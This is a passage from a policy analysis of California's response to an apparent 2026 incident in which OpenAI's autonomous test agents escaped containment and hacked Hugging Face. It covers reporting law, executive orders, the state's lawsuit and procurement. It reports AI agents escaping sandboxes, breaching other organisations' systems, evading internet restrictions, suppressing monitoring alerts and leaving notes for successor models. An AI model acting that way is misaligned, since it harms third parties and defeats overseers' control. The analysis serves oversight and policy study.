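Even if Cal OES had had the power to order a shutdown in July, it would have had no reason to do so during the attack, because OpenAI had not yet worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection a week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. The state's first problem was therefore a lack of information, and its lack of authority would have mattered only if it had known about the danger in time.

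A shorter deadline would not have solved this on its own, because the deadline runs from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the current 15-day limit would have required a report by 4 August, and the 48-hour limit that the state's advisers later proposed would have required one by 22 July. OpenAI had told the public before either date.

OpenAI might have been able to warn the state earlier, though. It has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. A report then would have reached the state at least 40 days before the attack. Cal OES could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the activity, and a state with authority to act could have ordered the company to stop the tests until it had secured them. Either step would have required the law to cover loss of control without injury and OpenAI to recognise what it was seeing.

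Nobody outside OpenAI can say with much confidence how clear the signs were. The company limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June through 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". If the signs in May were clear, the state lost more than a month in which it could have responded, but if they were ambiguous, a wider reporting duty might have produced only an odd report that Cal OES had no reason to treat as urgent.

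A report under SB 53 also would not have shown whether OpenAI had handled the signs properly, because the act requires only a short statement of what happened. To find out, the state would have needed a right to investigate or an auditor with wider access than METR and Redwood had.

### From the hearing to the executive order

OpenAI soon asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which the company supported amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

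Constantin, writing on 24 August, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Engadget dates the company's opposition to 2024, when the bill before the Legislature was SB 1047, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill. Either way, the company's position had shifted. Its request dealt with detection, the first step to fail, and might have made the May activity harder to overlook. But the conduct it described closely matched the Hugging Face attack, so a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems might not be covered. The passages Engadget quotes also don't ask for any new state power over models.

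Senator Scott Wiener was more critical of the compromise he had made in SB 53. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 "meaningful and impactful" but did not think the work was done. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, since the state would have had several ways to invoke it. A former OpenAI employee told the site that the vetoed bill would have sped up state AI policy by, "very roughly", two years.

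These claims are hard to check. SB 1047's provisions on safeguards and audits might have led OpenAI to find the weakness in its test environment. Its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would have helped only after someone noticed the agents had escaped. Wiener was also running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. Two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

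In early September Wiener took a different approach and joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the pace of AI advances was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They had written three of the country's main frontier AI laws and did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but they evidently doubted that a new law would arrive soon enough.

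Newsom signed his first statutes after the attack, the auditing laws SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. According to Mondaq, auditors must register with the state from 2029 before checking an AI company's compliance with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for what it calls independent verification organisations. It also gives companies an incentive to hire them, because a court hearing a claim about harm from a model may take an audit into account. Neither law makes audits compulsory or widens SB 53's reporting duties.

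Newsom went further on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. It moved some of the auditing laws' deadlines forward by about a year, and told the state's Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Newsom asked in the order how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having someone independent verify the companies' safety frameworks, and requiring an emergency shutoff. He had vetoed some of these ideas two years earlier.

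An executive order cannot amend a statute, so developers' duties under SB 53 stayed the same. In October, legislators held another hearing, where they questioned AI company executives and experts (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

### The November recommendations

The agencies met their deadline. The Government Operations Agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its four outside advisers were Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

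| Subject | SB 53 | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Mostly events that have already caused injury or catastrophic harm | A wider range |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |
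| Emergency shutdown | No duty on developers and no state power | Developers show that they can do it, and the state may order it |

Independent testing would probably do the most for early warning, because it doesn't depend on the developer noticing a problem or choosing to report it. Under the proposal, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continually. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from investigators whom OpenAI had let in and whose questions it had limited, and the proposal would remove both weaknesses.

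CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill. The advisers also suggested that officials might assign verifiers to companies rather than let companies pick their own. That would ease the pressure on verifiers to stay on good terms with the companies.

Several recommendations would reverse concessions from 2025. An earlier version of SB 53, for example, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and the California State Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of that protection among the late amendments. Ideas the Legislature had already considered seem to have become acceptable again because of the attack. The state learned more from it about how much weight to give opponents' objections than about what to put in a law. In September, Wiener said the framework he laid out in 2024 was "still being used to guide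 policy in 2026".

The advisers went beyond SB 1047's main ideas in one area. They want developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and they want the state to be able to limit the practice if it creates a material risk of catastrophe. They did not recommend an immediate limit. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign for faster legislation, objects that by the time the danger is clear "it may be too late". Supporters and critics of SB 53 also disagreed about whether to wait for evidence.

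The report deals only with catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, it does not cover job losses, automated discrimination or harm to children's mental health, although it argues that a system for credentialing auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. Its proposals all require legislation, and if the Legislature does nothing, Cal OES will keep receiving reports under the 2025 definitions.

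### Waiting for a bill

Newsom ordered the recommendations 67 days after the intrusion ended, and the agencies delivered them 59 days later, making the total delay 126 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Intrusion ends | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 3 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI identifies its agents and says so publicly | 7–8 |
| 10 August | Assembly hearing | 28 |
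| 9 September | Newsom signs two auditing laws | 58 |
| 18 September | Executive Order N-9-26 | 67 |
| 16 November | Recommendations completed | 126 |
| 23 November | Newsom says his administration has drafted legislation | 133 |
| 7 December | New Legislature due to convene | 147 |

Two months is a short time for a government to write 85 pages of detailed policy, but the recommendations reached legislators just as they were running out of time. The two-year session ended on 30 November, and every unfinished bill died with it, as legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new Legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

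On 23 November Newsom asked lawmakers to act within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) quotes him saying that his successor's team would get it done, but "five, six months later". On that estimate, California would have a new law around May or June 2027, about ten or eleven months after the attack. A special session could be faster, since laws passed in one can take effect immediately, but Micheli thought legislators were unlikely to hold one in December.

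Four lawmakers, whom Newsom didn't name, had drafted bills by 1 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Separately, Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. None of them could formally introduce a bill before the new Legislature convened. Newsom also planned a second executive order so that agencies could start administrative work before any bill passed.

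The prospects for a law look fairly good. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". But SB 53 shows how much a bill can lose between its first draft and a governor's signature. A strict reporting rule may also seem less urgent to legislators in May than it did in September, particularly if several months pass without another serious incident. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, so he will not be there to steer the bills.

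### Washington and the developers

The federal government did not fill the gap. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little. That month Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

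On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord was ready seven weeks before California's recommendations, but it doesn't give any official the power to check whether a company has complied or to act if it hasn't.

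OpenAI acted before any government did. In July it had already paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It disclosed that incident the day before it announced its link to the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, 36 days after the attack ended, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

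OpenAI announced another pause a month later, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September. The pause covered all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and any use of them with outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

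OpenAI delayed one model and restricted others without being ordered to, apparently at considerable cost. A government with authority to act might have ordered much the same. This is evidence that warnings can be useful even when governments lack legal powers, because the developer can also act on them and has more control over its models than any regulator could have.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that voluntary action is enough. The incident on 20 September came after the first pause, so that pause had not solved the problem. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and its restraint does not bind its competitors. In July, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, had found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development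 near certain danger points. OpenAI paused while legislators, reporters and the state attorney general, who has since sued the company, were watching it closely, and a company that nobody suspected would have had less reason to stop.

### Where the information came from

Almost nothing in the public record of the attack came from mandatory reporting. Hugging Face revealed the intrusion, and OpenAI then identified the source. METR and Redwood supplied much of the detail, with OpenAI's permission. In public, Cal OES mainly explained that the act did not apply.

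SB 53 may still have helped produce the response. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the act's limited approach, arguing that its reporting provisions are meant to give policymakers the information they need to refine the law. The reports did not provide that information here, but the act gave legislators a definite threshold to examine at the August hearing, and it gave OpenAI and Newsom a text to propose changes to. Without a statute, the state would have had to begin by arguing about which companies to regulate and what counted as an incident. Having one probably saved some time, though it is difficult to say how much.

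The defence is weaker on how legislators will learn of the next incident. Hugging Face noticed the attack and chose to publish, and OpenAI came forward only afterwards. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German website in May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack. If that incident had become public at the time, legislators could have started work sooner, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to check its other tests. SB 53 did not require companies to report it, or the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later made public.

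Cal OES has a fair point that the state shouldn't receive a report about every cybersecurity problem at an AI company, because a small office could miss the serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones. But incidents in which agents act outside their limits do not seem very common yet. The attorney general has referred to 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If all 80 had happened in a single year and been reportable, Cal OES would have received fewer than two reports a week. The true number may be much higher, but the state cannot find out without a wider reporting rule.

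Public alarm about other events also contributed to the response, and the Hugging Face attack alone might have led to little more than a hearing. Between the attack and Newsom's September order, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. CalMatters attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm and notes that he is likely to run for president in 2028.

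Reports that stay confidential at Cal OES could not have caused that kind of alarm. If incidents lead to laws mainly by frightening the public, widening SB 53's reporting duty while keeping the reports confidential would give officials better information but might do little to speed up legislation. Legislators would need either faster access to the reports or a habit of acting before voters demand it. The annual summary may not mention the attack, since Cal OES does not regard it as a critical safety incident.

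Voluntary disclosure also gives legislators an uneven sample of incidents. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Meta has since done the same. KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. California requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data, but no comparable rule requires a developer to disclose that its own model carried out a breach.

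## How warnings feed lawsuits and investigations

Courts can act on some warnings that a regulator has no power to act on. Under laws much older than SB 53, a judge can order a company to change its practices or pay for harm, and a plaintiff can use the company's own disclosures as evidence. If such lawsuits succeed, critics are wrong to say that nobody has the authority to use what AI developers disclose. California is testing this approach in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

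### How a disclosure becomes evidence

Because the public can't sue under SB 53, most people who want to use the disclosed information in court need another law.

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Attorney General | A large developer failed to disclose or report, misled the public, or broke its own framework | Civil penalties |
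| Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and restitution, plus penalties in public cases |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities; people with a special injury of their own | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An order to end the nuisance |
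| Negligence or product liability | People who suffered harm | Careless conduct or a defective product, which caused the harm | Damages |

A court can compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards it had promised. SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public, but only the Attorney General could sue under the act.

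A framework can also help a plaintiff who sues for negligence. The court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the company's own policy is some evidence of what it considered reasonable. A related claim, negligent undertaking, covers someone who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private complaint filed in San Francisco, includes this claim alongside defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiff still has to prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury, which can't be proved from a framework.

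Risk assessments matter because companies are more likely to be liable for harm they could have foreseen. If a developer has written that its model can find and exploit software flaws, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the model to break into someone's computers. The plaintiff must still show that a reasonable company would have taken some further precaution, and that this precaution would have prevented the harm.

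A company's false assurance about safety can itself be a deceptive practice. Before it sued OpenAI, California had brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 23andMe over a 2023 data breach. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026), a collection of press releases, includes the state's allegation that 23andMe advertised security that met the highest industry standards but did not notice an intruder in its systems for five months.

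Public assurances are also easy to use in a complaint, because a plaintiff can quote them before obtaining any internal documents. In its own suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but relies on "information and belief" for the rest. But it is much easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one, so these lawsuits may encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

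### California v. OpenAI

The investigations began with public information. On 4 August, 22 days after the intrusion ended, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, relying on press reports and Hugging Face's interim technical report (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement. OpenAI was free to refuse the request.

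The letter also told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including records of earlier intrusions and of any model that had left notes for future versions of itself, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. SB 53 does not require anything this detailed. OpenAI promised to give the attorneys general its technical report once it finished its review. By 24 August, Alabama had gone further and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

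California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September. He already had unusual legal power over the company because, when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. On 30 September he announced a subpoena covering the hack and other incidents and risks, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

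He sued 47 days later. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first a state has filed specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The 31-page complaint makes two claims, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly about what OpenAI told people. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The state must show that these assurances were likely to mislead people, but not that any particular customer lost money. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, an admission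 that helps the state. The claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The state's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and that California says the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This may be the harder claim to prove. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests, and had not affected other public models or datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI could argue that a contained intrusion at one company did not harm the public. The state counters by citing other alleged incidents,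 including some at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and by stressing what similar attacks could do to hospitals or power grids.

Bonta also needs to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. His office also points out in the complaint that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can foresee a type of accident that has never happened.

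The state wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement) and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

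If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The injunction matters most for early warning, though, because it could change how OpenAI runs its next test.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar failures. Those disclosures may make the suit look selective, but they aren't much of a legal defence, because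 other companies' carelessness wouldn't make OpenAI's testing safe or its assurances true.

### Twenty-seven incidents and more than eighty

According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of them.

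The larger number is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of autonomous agents during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks, and some of the incidents may have been minor. Bonta's office more loosely describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". The smaller number is the state's count of what OpenAI had made public. Neither number measures scale well, since an attack by about 700 agents apparently counts as one incident.

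The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, because the company was still reviewing its past activity and may not have finished checking some incidents. But Mint reports that on 16 September OpenAI had published a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI knew about the other incidents and left them out because they seemed unimportant, the state could argue that the policy was a misleading assurance.

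This is still fairly good evidence that officials who can demand answers learn more than the public does from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI had published more about its failures than most of its competitors and was under intense scrutiny, yet the state obtained a count about three times as high. According to NPR, the count was also higher than what outside researchers had found. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to the subpoena or in informal talks, but the company would have known that the state could compel an answer.

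The legal power to demand answers has limits too. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, and accuses it of stonewalling and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests it doesn't expect to get all of it from the company.

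The lawsuit also made the number public, which confidential reports to Cal OES would not have done. Hospitals and legislators can now see that OpenAI's public record was incomplete, but not what happened in the unpublished cases.

### Whether existing law was enough

On one reading of the case, California already had the authority that critics of SB 53 thought was missing. Bonta didn't need a new statute to demand records or seek an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models. His claims also cover conduct that SB 53 leaves out, such as a loss of control that hurts nobody. This weakens the argument that a warning is useless unless an AI law includes its own power to intervene.

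But he sued 126 days after the intrusion ended, on the same day that the governor's advisers completed their recommendations for a new law. In the meantime, another agent had escaped during the training run of 20 September, even though OpenAI had tightened its security. The complaint says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. A court could order OpenAI to make such runs stop automatically, but the state did not sue until eight weeks after the second escape.

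A court order against OpenAI may still be a long way off. The California Attorney General and two district attorneys sued MV Realty, a property company, in December 2023, according to the Attorney General's office. Nine months later they won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. At that pace, the first order against OpenAI would come in August 2027, later than Governor Newsom's estimate for a new AI law. One property case is only a rough guide, and judges can act within days in an emergency, but the state would have to know about the emergency in time and be able to prove it.

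The lawsuit still came quickly by the office's standards. The office took more than two and a half years to sue 23andMe after that company confirmed its breach. It probably moved faster this time in large part because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had published so much, and because the attack led to political pressure.

An injunction would also bind only OpenAI. Other developers might copy the required safeguards to avoid being sued, but they would not have to, and a settlement would set no precedent. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a broader suit against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Mint. They argued that a court could use the same unfair-competition law to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI. Because the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, they must also show that they lost money or property. A judge may hesitate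 to halt an industry under a statute with no provisions on AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, could reach more companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it was not a response to the attack. The FTC could find out whether other developers also know of many more incidents than they have made public, which California's case against one company can't establish. But an inquiry only gathers information and may end without any action.

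General law gives governments some authority to act, but mostly after something has gone wrong, so it is better suited to preventing a second attack than a first. The Hugging Face case shows little about how useful SB 53's reports are in court, because the known evidence came from OpenAI's publications, outside investigators and the state's own questions.

### Whether lawsuits make companies write down less

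A company that expects its documents to appear in a complaint has a reason to produce fewer of them. Bonta's complaint quotes heavily from OpenAI's own work. According to the Associated Press, it cites an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research from a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers and governments need to see such findings, but a cautious lawyer might now advise a company not to publish them, or not to do the research.

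The incentive is simple to write down. Let *D* be the extra legal cost a company expects if it discloses an incident, *P* the cost it would bear if someone caught it staying silent, and *q* the chance of being caught. On cost alone, disclosure is the better choice only if

$$qP > D$$

Suppose the penalty *P* is SB 53's maximum of $1 million and half of all concealed incidents are discovered. The expected penalty for concealing an incident is then $500,000, so silence is cheaper whenever disclosure would add more than that in expected legal costs. A serious lawsuit could easily cost more. For incidents that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report, the act imposes no penalty for silence.

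Confidential reporting lowers *D* because potential plaintiffs don't see the report. But SB 53's exemption from public-records requests does not by itself stop a plaintiff who has already sued from demanding the company's own records.

A safe harbour lowers *D* further by protecting a company that reports promptly. California has a limited version for repairs, where a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. Legislators could extend similar protection to incident reports while still letting plaintiffs prove the underlying facts by other means. The protection should not cover reckless conduct, or a company could take a serious risk and avoid the consequences by reporting it.

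Penalties for silence work only if concealment is likely to be discovered. Subpoenas, independent testing and protected whistleblowers all make discovery more likely, but they help less when nobody wrote anything down. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to keep records of what their models do.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that liability has silenced OpenAI. After Bonta announced his investigation, the company published both findings that the complaint cites. Silence can also make a company's legal position worse. California alleges, among other things, that 23andMe misled customers about its breach after discovering it. And a developer without records will struggle to prove that it took reasonable care. But OpenAI was under unusually close watch, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to see how the suit affected its competitors' record-keeping.

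SB 813, one of the auditing laws Newsom signed in September, gives companies a reason to produce more evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A plaintiff could still win against an audited company.

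An audit could also help the plaintiff. Under the companion law, AB 1405, the auditor must record any deficiencies, the measures needed to fix them and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report for at least ten years. If the company ignored a serious finding, the report would be strong evidence against it. This should make audits more useful for safety, but it also gives a company with known problems a reason to avoid being audited, since audits remain voluntary.

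The legal benefit depends on how strict the audits are. If courts give much weight to an easy audit, companies will gain some legal protection without becoming safer. AB 1405 is meant to prevent this with independence rules, including a ban on auditors evaluating their own earlier work. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the auditors SB 813 will recognise, so the provision is unlikely to help OpenAI in the current case.

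### When the model has no identifiable operator

The case against OpenAI is relatively simple in one respect, because everyone agrees whose agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the models on its own systems and could match the attack to its tests, though doing so took a week. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on rented computers, no developer would have had records to check, and Hugging Face might have known what happened to its servers but never learned whom to sue.

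If an attacker uses a model whose weights were released publicly, the victim could try suing the developer. A published risk assessment might show that the developer foresaw such an attack, and courts sometimes hold companies responsible for misuse they should have expected. But the developer could argue that someone else removed the safeguards and chose the target. The victim would also have to prove which model the attacker used, and that may be difficult if the attacker altered it. Some developers are abroad or have too little money to pay a judgment.

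Causation gets harder to prove as more open-weight models reach the same level of capability. If an attacker could have downloaded any of five such models, each developer can argue that its own release made no difference. A court order would also achieve little, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

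## How warnings guide government purchasing and defensive preparation

A government that can't stop a model's release, and would struggle to sue over one, can still decide which AI products it buys and how well it protects its own computers, because neither requires legal power over developers. On 30 March 2026 Governor Newsom of California ordered state departments to work out what AI companies should have to certify when they sell to the state. Eight days later Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair the flaws first. Such repairs are a form of defensive preparation, which means reducing the harm a capability can do without restricting the model.

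### How safety information enters a contract

Before signing a contract, a public buyer can require the seller to certify that it has certain policies or safeguards. The contract can then set conditions, such as reporting incidents within two days or letting the buyer test each new version. A seller that breaks these conditions may lose the contract. In serious cases, the government can suspend the seller from bidding while it investigates, or bar it for a fixed period.

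Purchasing conditions probably help early warning most because they can keep producing information for years, while a certification describes a company only on the day it signs. Daniel Kim, who ran California's Department of General Services under two governors, wrote that the state needed "ongoing monitoring that makes the rest credible".

California's Department of General Services has told vendors to disclose when and how they use generative AI, according to GovTech's *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*. Since January 2024, state agencies have also had a standard form for assessing the technology's risks, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). But a buyer can receive the disclosure and complete the form without learning what went wrong in the developer's own tests.

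### What became of California's order

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave the two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The list was open-ended, so the departments could have added cyberattacks or loss of control, but Newsom did not ask them to.

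He also asked for changes to the rules on suspension and ineligibility, so that the state would not do business with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Even a serious warning would not be enough to exclude a company under this standard. California would have to win in court before it could use the standard to exclude OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment about unsafe testing might not count as one about privacy or civil liberties.

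Some reporters overstated the order. The Decoder's *California sets its own AI rules for state contractors*, for example, describes it as requiring contractors to have safeguards. The order only called for recommendations, which the state "may" put into contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", and Mondaq notes that it lacks the force of law and does not require agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

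The deadline was 28 July, according to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI*. That was 15 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. The state does not appear to have published the recommendations. Fifty-two days after the deadline, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He referred to the March order in the preamble but did not mention any certification resulting from it.

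There is only weak evidence that the order had an effect anyway. NationGraph's *California’s AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* counts nine AI-related requests for bids in California in the 30 days to 27 August, about three times the monthly average, and links the rise to the deadline. But the same article reports 17 for July 2025, before the order existed, and several of the new buyers were local bodies that the order does not cover, such as the San Diego Police Department.

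By November the Governor of California was proposing baseline standards for all AI companies, including those that sell nothing to the state. Certification would matter less if the Legislature passed these standards. Until then, purchasing is faster, because a governor can change the state's buying terms without a bill. California had this option throughout the months after the attack and seems to have made little use of it.

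### Whether buyers may read the confidential reports

Cal OES and the Attorney General could probably use their discretion under SB 53 to share a relevant incident report with the Department of General Services. The act provides no clear route for sharing a report with cities or school districts, which aren't state agencies. The summaries of internal-use risks would be even harder to share because of the need-to-know rule within Cal OES.

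The act limits what the state may release, but it does not appear to stop a developer from handing over its own report. A government buyer could therefore ask for the report as a condition of sale. The contract would need confidentiality terms, because the act's exemption from public-records requests covers reports sent to Cal OES or the Attorney General and might not cover a copy in a purchasing file.

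A contract can also define an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A state agency buying from OpenAI, for example, could have required a report whenever an agent left its test environment, and might then have heard about the irregular activity in May. But the requirement has to bind the developer, because agencies often buy AI as part of another company's software, and that company may know nothing about the developer's internal tests.

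### How much a government's custom weighs

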